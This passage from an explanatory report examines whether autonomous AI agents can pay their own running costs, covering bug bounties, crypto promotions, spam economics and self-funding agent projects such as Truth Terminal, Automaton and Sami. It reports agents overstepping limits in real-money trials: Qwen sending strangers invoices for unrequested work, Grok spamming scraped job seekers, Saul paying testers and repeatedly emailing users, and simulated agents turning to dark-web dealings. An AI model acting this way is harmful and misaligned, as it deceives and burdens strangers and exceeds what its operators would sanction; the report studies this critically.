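A sponsor can also try an AI model before offering any money. Google says its own tools can now explain bugs and suggest fixes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. If other sponsors do the same, more of the tasks offered to the public will be ones that a good model has already failed to complete, and an agent running on the same model would be at a disadvantage in competing for them. Some sponsors won't have the time or inclination to try a model first. Google itself still pays for security improvements to its open-source projects through a separate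 programme, and it now refers people who find flaws to that programme.

### Promotional campaigns

New cryptocurrency projects often use "bounty" in a different sense, to mean paying strangers for publicity. The organiser sets aside a pool of the project's tokens and awards points for social media posts, articles, translations or sign-ups. When the campaign ends, the organiser divides the pool among participants in proportion to their points. They usually receive tokens, not dollars, and the tokens may be worth nothing if the project fails.

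These campaigns suit automated entrants unusually well. A language model can write posts and translations at almost no cost, and organisers tend to count activity because they can't easily measure whether a post persuaded anyone. One operator can also gain by entering many times. Suppose 500 people share tokens worth $10,000, or $20 each. If an operator adds 1,500 automated accounts that each do as much work as a person, the share per account drops to $5 and the operator collects $7,500.

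Organisers have good reason to prevent this, since they would be paying for an audience of machines. They commonly set a minimum age or number of followers for accounts, limit the number of entries, reject copied text and have someone check the posts. Some require proof of identity before paying. These rules favour people with established accounts, and an honest agent with one new account might earn $5 in tokens that it could not sell. The advertised size of a pool is therefore a poor guide to income, since it is based on the tokens' value before anyone has tried to sell them.

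### An agent sent after $5,000

An agent can pursue an advertised prize and earn nothing. *I deployed an AI agent to chase a $5,000 bounty*, a developer's anecdote from May 2026, describes an agent entered on Arena42, a platform where AI agents compete. The agent started with 200 of the platform's credits. Over 17 hours it spent 194 of them and joined 22 competitions, but won none and earned $0. During that time it took part in a dating show, lost a game of Werewolf and posted some philosophy.

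The developer had told the agent to climb the credit leaderboard, though, not to earn money. It briefly reached third place without winning anything, and one reader suggested that the leaderboard was partly cosmetic. One run with a poorly chosen goal provides almost no evidence of what a well-directed agent could earn.

Arena42 admits agents as participants, which removes one obstacle. The post advertises more than 19,000 agents, 75 live competitions and payouts in digital dollars, but none of this shows what a typical agent earns. A market may also hold less money than it advertises, as the agent that emailed Schneier found. Even if Arena42 pays every prize in full, competition among 19,000 agents makes it hard for any one of them to earn a living.

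### What happens when many agents enter

In ordinary freelance work, competition pushes down the price. A bounty has a fixed price, so competition reduces each entrant's chance of winning it. Suppose a prize is worth B dollars, each attempt costs c dollars, and n equally good agents try for it. An agent can expect to make

B/n − c

If n agents are equally likely to win a bounty of B dollars, and each attempt costs c dollars, each agent's expected profit is B/n − c. New agents have a reason to enter while this is above zero, so entry stops at about n = B/c. With a $500 prize and attempts that cost $5, that means 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of winning. Together they spend $500, the full value of the prize, so their average profit is zero.

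Cheaper models make this worse for agents, because halving the cost of an attempt doubles the number that enter. An agent better than its rivals can still profit. But agents built on the same few models will often find the same flaws, and only the first to report one gets paid. About a fifth of XBOW's reports were duplicates in 2025, when far fewer people had comparable tools. Stenberg now sees detailed duplicates that he thinks people could not have written independently.

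Buyers have also started to change what they pay for reports of security flaws. SecurityWeek reports that Google cut the base reward for memory errors in its Chrome browser to $500, and some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of their former size. Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million and favours flaws that are hard for AI tools to find. In the Help Net Security interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Sprague predicted that routine medium-severity flaws would earn less, while those needing deeper investigation would earn as much as before or more.

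HackerOne's totals suggest that the average payment is already falling. Sprague said that payouts to researchers grew 26% year on year in the first half of 2026. If the 76% growth in reports covers roughly the same period, and the share of valid reports did not change, the payment per valid report fell by about 28% (1.26/1.76 = 0.72). Total payouts are still rising, so agents have more money to compete for.

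Charges like Firedancer's would remove many of the weaker entrants. Sophos's average return was $85 per submission, so a $100 charge would make the average report lose money. An agent that got paid for half its reports, at $447 each, would expect about $223 per report, well above the charge. It might even do better than before, with fewer rivals and faster decisions. But it would have to pay the charge up front, so an agent that starts with a few dollars could not submit its first report.

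### Earning with an agent and earning alone

Most of the bounty money that AI now helps to earn goes to people. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a programme that pays researchers a mid-six-figure sum each year for reporting flaws in WordPress, the website software. The share of reports in which researchers said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in spring 2026. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 85% of researchers said they were building their AI skills, and 68% said AI had led them to pursue more complex flaws with higher bounties.

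These researchers typically choose the target, decide whether a finding matters and hold the account that receives the money. Their success shows that AI makes bounty hunting more productive, but an agent could earn the same money alone only if it could also do all three of those things.

Human review may be a small part of the work in some cases. De Moor said that XBOW's false-positive rate was between zero and 10%, depending on the type of flaw, so the staff who reviewed its reports may have rejected few of them. The company contributed more by choosing where to look, paying for the computing and holding an account that HackerOne would accept. An agent could learn to choose targets, but HackerOne would require human review even if the agent never made a mistake.

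Sprague thinks people are still better than agents at judging how a flaw affects a particular business, such as a refund process that customers could abuse. She declined to predict how long that would last. If agents caught up, researchers would have less to add, but they could still run the agents and collect the bounties.

### The payout records that are missing

Qu and colleagues want benchmarks that test whether agents can support themselves under realistic market conditions. Freelance and bounty platforms already have much of the information needed. A freelance site could allow 100 agents to work for six months, tell clients what they were hiring, and publish the number of bids, jobs won, deliveries accepted, refunds and dollars paid. A bounty platform could do the same for accounts it knows are automated.

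The earnings record would be convincing only if the agents chose their own jobs and nobody corrected their work. An independent auditor would need to match the reported income to actual payments. The auditor would also need to count every agent that started and every cost, including bidding fees, as in the proposed year-long trial of online businesses. Prizes paid in a new token should count at the price the agent sold the tokens for.

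The figures for each stage would be as useful as the total. If clients accepted most of the work but rarely hired the agents, better models would help less than a good reputation, which takes time to build. If clients hired the agents but rejected their work, the Remote Labor Index would be the right measure of progress. The platforms should also publish results for a second six months, to show how much of any profit remains after other people launch the same agent.

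## Does spam or deceptive selling pay?

An agent can message strangers instead of waiting for someone to post a job or a bounty. If each message costs almost nothing, one buyer in many thousands might be enough to make a profit. In two trials with real money by the research group Bottleneck Labs, agents chose this approach without anyone telling them to. They sent thousands of unwanted messages, and no customer paid them.

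### An app, 24 hours and $350

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first trial, which took place in July 2026. An agent called Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, took charge of GutCheck, an iPhone app that was already in Apple's store and had 61 users. The app is a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome, according to 褚's *GPT-5.6当老板* (2026). Saul had its own computer, full access to the app's code, an email account, $250 in a bank account and a $100 virtual card.

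Saul was told to grow the business as much as possible. Under the full instructions, which 褚 reproduces, if revenue and users did not grow significantly within 24 hours, the company would close permanently and money left in the bank would count for nothing. This gave Saul a strong reason to increase the user count and no reason to save money, so the trial is a poor test of how it would have behaved if told to make a profit.

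Saul started well by checking the company's cash, users and subscriptions, finding several things to improve in the app, and reasoning that finding users was a better use of the day than programming. It then spent most of its time looking for somewhere to promote the app. Barriers against automated users kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, and login errors stopped it from advertising through Apple and Meta. It also did nothing for three hours because it didn't notice that the web browser had used up the computer's memory.

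As the deadline approached, Saul paid $99.50 for 50 people to test the app and gave them an incentive to buy it, in effect paying people to become customers. It also repeatedly emailed people who had signed up to try early versions. *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise* reports a post by the company's founder saying that one user complained of spam. In the last 12 hours Saul changed the price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending with a free app.

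Saul's most successful approach to a stranger was honest. The agent asked the founder of a patients' forum for permission to mention the app there, and the founder agreed within hours. When the forum's bot protection blocked Saul, the founder agreed to post the message himself.

The day ended with 66 users, no new revenue and a balance of $250.50. The balance had fallen by exactly the price of the testers, so they seem to have been Saul's only purchase. Some of the five new users may have been testers.

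Bottleneck Labs' headline gives the loss as $447, which is $347.50 more than the fall in the balance. The difference is probably the cost of running the model, though *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise* notes that the original post never explains the figure. The amount is plausible given how much text the model processed. Saul's model read 320.7 million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text), and thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* gives the price of GPT 5.6 Sol as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At full price, the reading alone would have cost about $1,600. But an agent rereads much the same history at every step, and AI companies usually discount repeated text heavily. If most of the text qualified for a 90% discount, the bill would be a few hundred dollars.

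### Seven agents told to make money

The second trial ran in August, and Bottleneck Labs published it in September 2026. Seven models each started with $300, a computer, an email address and a Stripe account, but no product. Each had 72 hours, and the instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, built a service called CodeProbe that checked public software projects for problems. It emailed free reports to the owners of a number of projects and offered a more thorough check for money. The service had some value, since one developer posted that he found his free report useful, as part of a deal Qwen had proposed. But Qwen sent so many emails that it reached its email provider's limit. It then paid for a second provider, which temporarily blocked it after another 113 messages.

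Qwen then sent 50 strangers invoices for work that they had not ordered and it had not done. The invoices were for $49 to $599 each and totaled $12,350. In its written reasoning, Qwen considered whether an unrequested invoice was too aggressive, but decided that because the recipients had already received a free report, billing them for the paid version was "a legitimate sales action". Since Qwen had questioned the invoices and still justified sending them, a simple reminder to consider whether an action is acceptable might not have stopped it.

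Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, chose to sell résumé rewrites because "people pay for that pain point immediately". It collected the email addresses of people who had posted in a public job seekers' thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Bottleneck Labs gives the number as 373 in one passage and about 780 in another. Grok offered them a free résumé check and a paid rewrite. When it reached its email limit, it too turned to invoices, which totalled $81.

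The job seekers answered with messages such as "STOP" and "stop spamming me". One started a public thread asking whether others were getting the same emails, which arrived about three times a day. Bottleneck Labs halted Qwen when it saw the recipients' complaints, and cancelled all the invoices. It also halted Grok after people complained in public, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026).

Other agents were less of a nuisance but no more successful. Muse 1.2 also built a résumé service. After spam filters blocked it, the agent ordered 6,000 fake page views and then did nothing for more than 50 hours, etailment reports. GPT 5.6 Sol, the model behind Saul, offered to repair web pages that were failing to attract customers. It sent 20 messages without getting a reply, spent $58 on advertising and received one $19 order, which the customer never paid for.

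The seven agents together sent 2,797 emails and $12,431 in invoices. They spent $359.80 from their bank accounts and $2,833.35 on model use, which averages about $456 per agent in total. Their only income was $5 that Grok paid itself, which Bottleneck Labs does not count.

Honest offers sent as spam earned nothing in three days, but the result for false invoices is less clear because Bottleneck Labs cancelled them too soon to show how many recipients would have paid. Qwen's invoices averaged $247, so two payments would have covered an average agent's costs, and busy companies do sometimes pay bills they don't owe. The agent could still lose that money if the recipients disputed the charges.

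### The arithmetic of spam

The income from a spam campaign is the product of four numbers:

revenue = messages sent × delivery rate × response rate × average price

The delivery rate is the share of messages that the recipients' mail servers accept, and the response rate is the share of accepted messages that lead to a sale. Spammers traditionally relied on sending an enormous number of messages because the response rate was tiny.

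The classic measurement is *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy took no money. They counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page, so their figures may be slightly too high. They followed almost 350 million pharmacy messages over 26 days.

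The table shows how many messages got through each stage, and how many of the 2,797 emails in the second Bottleneck Labs trial would get through at the same rates.

| Stage | Storm's pharmacy campaign | Same rates, 2,797 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 2,797 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 665 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.08 |
| Sales | 28 | 0.0002 |
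| Revenue | $2,731.88 | $0.02 |

The Storm botnet sent about 12.4 million messages for each sale. At that rate, the agents' emails together had roughly a 1 in 4,400 chance of producing a sale, and their expected revenue was two cents.

Even at Storm's huge volume, spam may not have been profitable for anyone who had to pay to send it. Kanich and colleagues cite a price of just under $80 per million messages. At that rate, sending this campaign would have cost over $25,000, about ten times what it brought in. They concluded that the people selling the drugs were probably the owners of the network, who sent the messages from their victims' computers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic and estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in around $7,000 a day.

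Agents that pay for their own computing are in a much worse position. The total cost of the second trial works out at $1.14 per email, more than 14,000 times the 2008 price. This overstates the cost of sending an extra email, because most of the money went on building products, searching and deciding what to do next, and an agent could have sent many more emails for very little extra. But email providers would not have accepted them. Qwen reached the limits of two providers within three days. Storm's owners had the same problem, since a widely used blocklist typically added a newly active machine about an hour and a half after it started sending spam, but they could carry on because they had thousands of other machines.

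Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns, and two older figures they mention show why. A 2003 newspaper investigation reported that a spammer known as the Buffalo Spammer made about one sale of a herbal stimulant per 2,800 messages. At that rate, the agents would have made one sale. Postal advertising got a response from about 2% of recipients but cost at least 25 cents a letter. The response rate for unsolicited messages can therefore vary by a factor of many thousands, depending on who gets them and what they offer.

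### Whether a personal message does better

AI might change the economics of spam, mainly because a language model can read a stranger's website or résumé and write a message that refers to it, which used to take a person several minutes. Reading 5,000 tokens about each recipient and writing 300 would cost 3.4 cents at GPT 5.6 Sol's prices. If the agent keeps $50 from each sale, it would cover that cost if about one recipient in 1,500 bought. With OpenAI's cheaper Luna model, at $1 and $6 per million input and output tokens, the break-even rate would be about one in 7,400. Both rates are thousands of times higher than Storm's, but the Buffalo Spammer's reported rate would be high enough to break even with Luna and about half the rate required with GPT 5.6 Sol.

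The agents made no sales from 2,797 messages, but this does not rule out a rate of one sale per 1,500 messages, because the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in about 930. The real upper limit is probably higher, because Grok repeatedly emailed the same people, and another email to someone who ignored the earlier ones hardly counts as a new attempt. Still, bad luck cannot explain the overall loss. Even at one sale per 930 messages, the agents would have made about three sales, worth $741 at Qwen's average price of $247, which is less than a quarter of what they spent.

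Smaller trials by individuals have not shown that AI-written messages do much better. In *I'm Running 20 Businesses With AI*, Vasquez MyGuy, who claims to be an AI agent, reports sending 53 cold emails in a week and getting no replies or sales. With so few messages, the true reply rate could be as high as about 5%. Nobody has confirmed that the author is an agent.

Recipients disagree about whether the messages have improved. In a 2026 Hacker News discussion about unsolicited emails to job seekers, one reader thought they were almost identical to those of ten years ago, with a form letter below a sentence of doubtful relevance. Another said they had become better targeted in the previous few months, and now read the first few lines to work out where the sender had got the information. That reader gave no sign of wanting to buy anything.

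A journalist did reply to one such email in March 2026. According to Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent*, an agent called Gaskell offered the reporter an "exclusive" on a technology networking event. The reporter answered mainly because the sender had identified itself as an AI, and soon found out that other journalists had received the same exclusive. The novelty of a message from an agent will wear off, as it seems to have done for the Stockholm café's customers.

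Personalized messages may also become less effective as they become common. People read a message that mentions their work partly because they assume someone took trouble over it, and they will have no reason to assume that once any sender can do it for a few cents. Another Hacker News reader expected to get five times as many of these messages now that they are so easy to write. If each recipient's total attention stays the same, each message would then produce about a fifth as many sales.

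The number of messages an agent can send before a provider blocks it limits its earnings even more. Qwen's second email account sent 113 before it was blocked. If one recipient in 1,500 bought a $50 product, 113 messages would bring in less than $4 on average, which is unlikely to cover even the cost of an account. A sender's good reputation helps much more than better writing, but spam destroys it. An agent that wrote 100 careful emails a week to people likely to want its product might do better, but that would be closer to ordinary sales work than to spam.

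### Who runs the operations that exist

People who use AI for fraud can make money without persuading anyone to buy anything. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (March 2026) describes an operation that DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising for fraud, discovered and named AutoBait. Its organisers used a language model to fill more than 200 websites with sensational slideshows, many of them nonsensical. The sites were designed to collect money from advertisers, who pay when a page displays their advertisements, so even a visitor who leaves after three slides brings in a fraction of a cent.

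Running websites for advertising income is a more promising use of cheap text than email, but the sites face a similar problem because they need visitors and advertising firms that keep paying. More than 200 sites could bring in a good income or almost none, depending on how many people visited them before DoubleVerify found them.

People ran AutoBait. The fraudsters wrote detailed instructions for the model and left them exposed in the websites' code, where DoubleVerify read them. The model produced text that the fraudsters would otherwise have had to pay someone to write, but people chose the scheme and stood to collect the money. People were also behind the criminal agent that Symantec caught. Gaskell was a student's experiment, not a fraud, and belonged to a team of seven agents with three human overseers. These cases fit the misuse view better than the idea of agents running scams for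 themselves.

Criminals who run agents successfully have good reason to keep quiet, so the known cases are probably not typical. Official fraud figures can't easily make up for this, because victims seldom know whether a person or a model wrote the message. An AI company that investigates misuse can see what someone asked its model to do, but generally not how much money the person made. A count of banned accounts or attempted scams therefore shows that criminals find AI useful, but is little evidence of whether an agent could earn enough to cover its own running costs.

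As with cheap work, a human fraudster can use the same model as an agent, and can also draw on stolen accounts, accomplices and years of experience in moving money. Unlike in selling posters, competition doesn't push down the price, because the victim never agreed to one. But more fraud leads banks and email providers to add checks, which usually hurt newcomers without established accounts first.

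### Harm without income

An agent can do harm without earning any money. If each of the 2,797 emails in the second trial took its recipient half a minute, together they took about 23 hours. If each of the 50 people who got an invoice from Qwen spent 15 minutes finding out what it was, that adds about 12 hours. At $30 an hour, this time is worth a little over $1,000. That is a modest sum, but it leaves out the anxiety of receiving a $599 bill and the disappointment of an unemployed person who opens a message hoping for a job offer and finds an advertisement.

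The harm this behaviour does to the public depends on how many messages an agent sends and what they say, so profit is the wrong test. The agent's income matters only if it determines how long the agent can continue. At $456 per agent, a careless operator could repeat the second trial many times. Bottleneck Labs was far from careless and recorded every message and every step of the agents' reasoning, yet by its own account it stopped Qwen because recipients complained. According to etailment, it now plans to run its experiments only in simulation. That will protect strangers but make it harder to learn how real customers and providers react.

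Losing money may make an agent more harmful. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, and they often tried harmful ways out, including dealings on the dark web. Saul's behaviour fits this pattern, because it began with honest work and turned to paid testers and repeated emails as its deadline approached. From one run, we cannot tell how much of this change was due to failure and how much to an instruction that threatened to close the company. Whether such behaviour reflects a motive of the agent's own is a separate question, since a person set the goal in both trials.

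An operation that loses money lasts only as long as its sponsor keeps funding it. The trials are good evidence that agents will behave badly when told only to make money, but they provide almost no evidence that bad behaviour would earn enough to pay for more agents.

Spam also hurts agents that behave well, because an email provider that has dealt with a spammer like Qwen has a reason to lower its limits for every automated account. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench did make a few sales under rules that, as Faisal lists them, banned cold outreach.

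### Measurements that would help

No responsible researcher can send deceptive messages to thousands of strangers to see how many pay, but a business with permission to email its customers could test honest messages. It could randomly send half its list a standard offer and the other half a message that a model had written for each person, then publish the deliveries, sales, refunds and complaints. Measuring a sale rate of around one in 1,500 to within about a fifth of its value would take some 100 sales, or about 150,000 messages, in each group. Customers who know a business are more likely to buy than strangers, so the useful result would be the ratio of the two groups' sale rates. If personal messages sold only two or three times as well as standard ones, AI would have done little to make spam profitable, but a ratio in the hundreds would be a reason for concern.

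The best evidence on fraud would come from the records of actual operations. When police or a payment company shut one down, they could publish what it took in, how much went back to victims, what it spent on models and accounts, and how many hours people worked on it. Kanich and colleagues obtained comparable figures in 2008 by observing a campaign that criminals were already running, so the researchers added no spam of their own. A handful of cases in which an agent chose its targets, replaced its blocked accounts and stayed in profit for months without human help would show that an agent can support itself by deception. If people did those jobs in every case, the cheaper text would mainly be saving criminals money.

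## Can earnings cover an agent's running costs?

In the trials described so far, a sponsor paid for the model and usually for everything else. Since 2024, a few projects have tried to build agents that cover their own costs. Some took in a lot of money, but it came from donors and speculators. An agent called Sami, which has the fullest public record of trying to sell its own work, earned about $55 in its first 85 days.

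### Gifts to Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X. Andy Ayrey, a researcher, built it from an open Llama model and gave it limited freedom to post, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on July 9, 2024, to a wallet address the bot had posted.

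More money came from a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that has no business behind it and whose price depends on attention. Someone created a coin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, in response to Truth Terminal's posts, and the bot endorsed it. Traders then sent coins to the bot's wallet. By mid-October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). That value was based on the market price at the time, which a large sale would have pushed down.

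Some accounts overstate what the bot did by itself. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, write that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself, but Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again of the First AI Agent* attributes the coin to an unidentified person. The article also says Ayrey acts on the bot's behalf after consulting it. Protos reports that Ayrey has admitted the bot often relies on human discretion. Although the wallet was known as the bot's, a person seems to have made the final decisions about the money.

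If every kind of income counts, Truth Terminal easily breaks even. Andreessen's gift alone would cover about four and a half years of running an agent at $30 a day. But the bot had no customers, and much of its appeal came from being the first of its kind.

### Spore.fun and the memecoin market

Spore.fun requires its AI agents to fund themselves with memecoins. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing, launched it in December 2024. Each agent issues its own coin when it is created and pays for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent creates new agents with slightly altered settings. If the coin doesn't reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down.

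Hu and Rong followed the project for four months and interviewed its developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but by May 18, 2025, only the original was still running. It had $114,072 in its wallet and a coin valued at $1.1 million. That valuation is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, not money the agent could spend. The wallet balance is more meaningful, but it does not show how much the agent had taken in or what its computing had cost.

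The income came from people who bought coins hoping to sell them for more. The coins of the first two offspring attracted large sums almost immediately, but the market then cooled. An agent's survival therefore depended heavily on demand from memecoin traders, and an agent could prosper one month and run out of money the next without changing what it did.

The project's rules allowed people only to watch, trade and vote, but its developers twice rewrote the launch procedure and kept a switch that could shut down any agent. They rewrote the procedure because automated traders were buying up new coins the moment they appeared, which wiped out one generation of agents. The agents also rented their computing from Phala's own network. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much protection are really living in the wild. A bigger problem in judging whether agents can cover their running costs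 is that no agent had to make anything a customer wanted to use.

### Automaton's credit balance

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in February 2026, is free software for starting an agent that is supposed to pay its running costs from its earnings. Its makers call it the first AI that can "earn its own existence", copy itself and evolve without a human. When someone installs it, the program creates a crypto wallet and asks for a first instruction. The agent can then use digital dollars to buy servers and model use from Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service.

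The agent's credit balance determines how it runs:

| State | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the best models and wakes often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible and looks for any way to earn |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Switching to a weaker model and working fewer hours slows an agent's losses but does not make it profitable. An agent with $100 and no income that spends $10 a day lasts ten days. If it cuts its costs by 90%, it lasts 100 days. That gives it longer to find a customer, but it is less capable and works less each day.

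Automaton's built-in rules forbid spam and fraud, and allow an agent to survive only by doing honest work that others choose to pay for. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* doubts that an agent close to running out of money would follow these rules, and notes that no one outside the project has evaluated it. According to ForkLog (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said such agents were "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people". If he is right, they will also struggle to find buyers.

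There is very little evidence that any instance of Automaton has covered its costs. Sigil Wen, who created Automaton, said in February that thousands of agents were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He was adding server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. This demand for servers doesn't show that the agents were earning money. Some may have paid him for the servers, but they could have done so with money from the people who launched them, since the software includes a command for an agent's creator to add funds.

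Wen was vague about which strategies made money, comparing successful agents to traders who keep their methods secret. An owner could reasonably keep a method secret and still publish monthly totals of income and costs.

One Automaton instance, Fortune Cat, described its first 230 hours in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, published by Tiphis. The article lists several "revenue models that actually work", starting with writing articles for tips, but gives no income for any of them. It ends by asking readers for tips. Fortune Cat had $7.61 in credits left, and all 371 worker agents it had launched were no longer running. Its default model, MiniMax M2.5, cost about a dollar an hour, so the credits would have bought less than eight hours of continuous use. No Automaton instance appears to have published accounts that show it breaking even.

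### Who pays for Sami

Sami is one of six agents in OpenLife, a Japanese research project that runs them on the open internet and lets them choose their own activities. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each agent started with $600 and was supposed to run until the money was gone. Sami started on March 27, 2026. After four days, it wrote in *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (2026) that it had 27 days left to become financially self-sustaining.

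The agent first submitted four code changes for bounties worth $375 in total. Sami reported that each bounty had more than 30 competing entries and that the project's page then disappeared. A marketplace for agents rejected the agent's bids. Two publishing platforms suspended its accounts, and a third limited how often it could post. In its second week it had its one early success, a $50 job building a bot for a client.

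Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a popular and much more impressive version of the story: researchers gave six agents $600 each and left them to run on their own, five ran out of money, and the sixth, Sami, survived by working. Enterprise DNA warns that this version comes from a single thread on X.

According to Masumori and colleagues, none of the six agents earned enough to keep going before its $600 ran out. From May 9, the team gave the agents a basic income of $15 a day and kept all six running. The researchers also created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. The agent Sami wrote in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* that "someone else funds the API calls", meaning its use of the model. Sami was still running in August, but that shows only that its sponsor was still paying.

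### How much Sami spent

The figures most people quote come from *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, which Sami published under the name samiopenlife. The spending figure is probably too high. It is exactly 79 times $30, which suggests that Sami multiplied a daily budget by the number of days instead of adding up bills. An earlier post, *What $15 a Day Buys You*, gives a budget of $15 a day and a total of $870 after 58 days. Sami had also reported the same $2,370 total on day 75. Sami starts each session with no memory of the last and relies on its notes, so a wrong figure could easily pass from one post to the next.

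The researchers' terms imply that Sami spent less in total, about $1,140 by day 79 if it used up its $600 by May 9 and then spent $15 a day.

The income is uncertain too. Sami published a book of its essays around day 79, and a stranger bought a copy for $5 on day 85. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income any of their agents earned on its own, outside tasks the team had assigned, so they do not seem to count the $50 job as independent income. In *Day 6*, written shortly before that job, Sami announced that it had joined Their Inc., a company Masumori also belongs to. The client may have had no connection with the project, but the $50 is weak evidence that Sami could find a customer by itself.

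The table applies the break-even condition to three versions of Sami's accounts. The last column shows how long Sami would take to break even if its costs fell 13-fold a year and its income stayed the same.

| Version of the accounts | Costs | Income | Share covered | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sami's own figures, 79 days | $2,370 | $50 | 2.1% | 18 months |
| Researchers' terms, 79 days | $1,140 | $50 | 4.4% | 15 months |
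| Researchers' terms, book sale only, 85 days | $1,230 | $5 | 0.4% | 26 months |

All three versions leave out some costs. Sami's budget covers only model use, so the server and the researchers' time are extra. One hour a week spent on repairs and accounts, at $30 an hour, would add about $340 over 79 days.

Expected revenue is even harder to estimate, because Sami had completed only one paid job. One job in 79 days is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from one job every two weeks to one every eight years. To cover running costs of $15 a day, Sami would need to sell three $5 books every day, before the payment platform took its fee.

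Sami could have cut its costs considerably. On its fourth day, it calculated that starting a session cost $0.73, most of it spent before Sami did any work, and that 14 sessions had cost $10.22. At that price, starting one session a day and doing nothing else would still have cost about $58 over 79 days, more than Sami earned. The researchers estimated that its forced overnight wake-ups cost only a few cents each, so careful scheduling might reduce costs much further, but Sami would still need something to sell.

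### If models keep getting cheaper

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If all of Sami's claimed spending fell that fast, work that cost $2,370 would cost about $182 in mid-2027 and $14 in mid-2028, when its $50 income would cover the bill. On these assumptions, even a business performing this poorly could break even well before the end of 2029.

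The break-even date depends heavily on how fast costs fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for two mathematics benchmarks, where the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.23-fold a year on the other. With the same starting figures, Sami would break even after about 14 months at the faster rate and after more than three years at the slower one. These rates may not apply to finding clients or choosing products, since nobody has measured how quickly the cost of doing those tasks well is falling.

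Server prices fall much more slowly than model prices. A basic server at $5 a month costs about $13 over 79 days. After two years of 13-fold declines in model prices, Sami's server would cost almost as much as its model, and together they would cost about $27. An agent that earned $50 could pay for both, but one that sold a single $5 book could not even pay for the server.

The bigger weakness in this calculation is the assumption that income stays the same, when rivals using the same cheaper models could push it down. Suppose the income from a fixed amount of work falls by a factor of f each year. After t years, the share of costs that the agent covers is

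(current income ÷ current costs) × (13/f)ᵗ

Using Sami's figures, break-even takes about two years instead of 18 months if income halves every year. If income falls fivefold a year, it takes about four years, which is beyond the end of 2029. If income falls as fast as costs, Sami never covers more than 2% of its costs. Whether an agent can cover its costs may depend less on how fast models get cheaper than on whether it can sell something whose price doesn't fall with them.

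Another OpenLife agent, nyx, ran a cheap local model instead of renting a leading one, but it too had earned nothing independently by mid-June. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. More agents will therefore have the option of running a local model, but their potential customers can run those models too.

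An agent may also have to pay for a better model to earn more. The 13-fold estimate assumes a fixed benchmark score, but clients in 2028 will compare an agent's work with what other models available then can do. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because higher scores took larger models and more reasoning. Running costs might therefore fall little for an agent that always used the latest model.

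Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, looked at how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete grows when only successes below a cost limit count. The length doubled about every three months even under the strictest limits, so an agent on a tight budget should be able to take on much longer jobs each year. Redwood cautions that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make typical work look less expensive than it is.

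Longer jobs help only if the agent can get them. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. They attribute Sami's lack of income partly to this and partly to how few ways agents have to earn money online. Cheaper models give an agent more attempts for the same money, but the extra attempts help very little if every platform rejects it.

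### Sales, gifts and speculation

Donations can pay for an agent's computing just as revenue from customers can, and the definition of resource autonomy that Qu and colleagues use allows donations. Donations therefore matter when judging whether one unusual agent could keep running.

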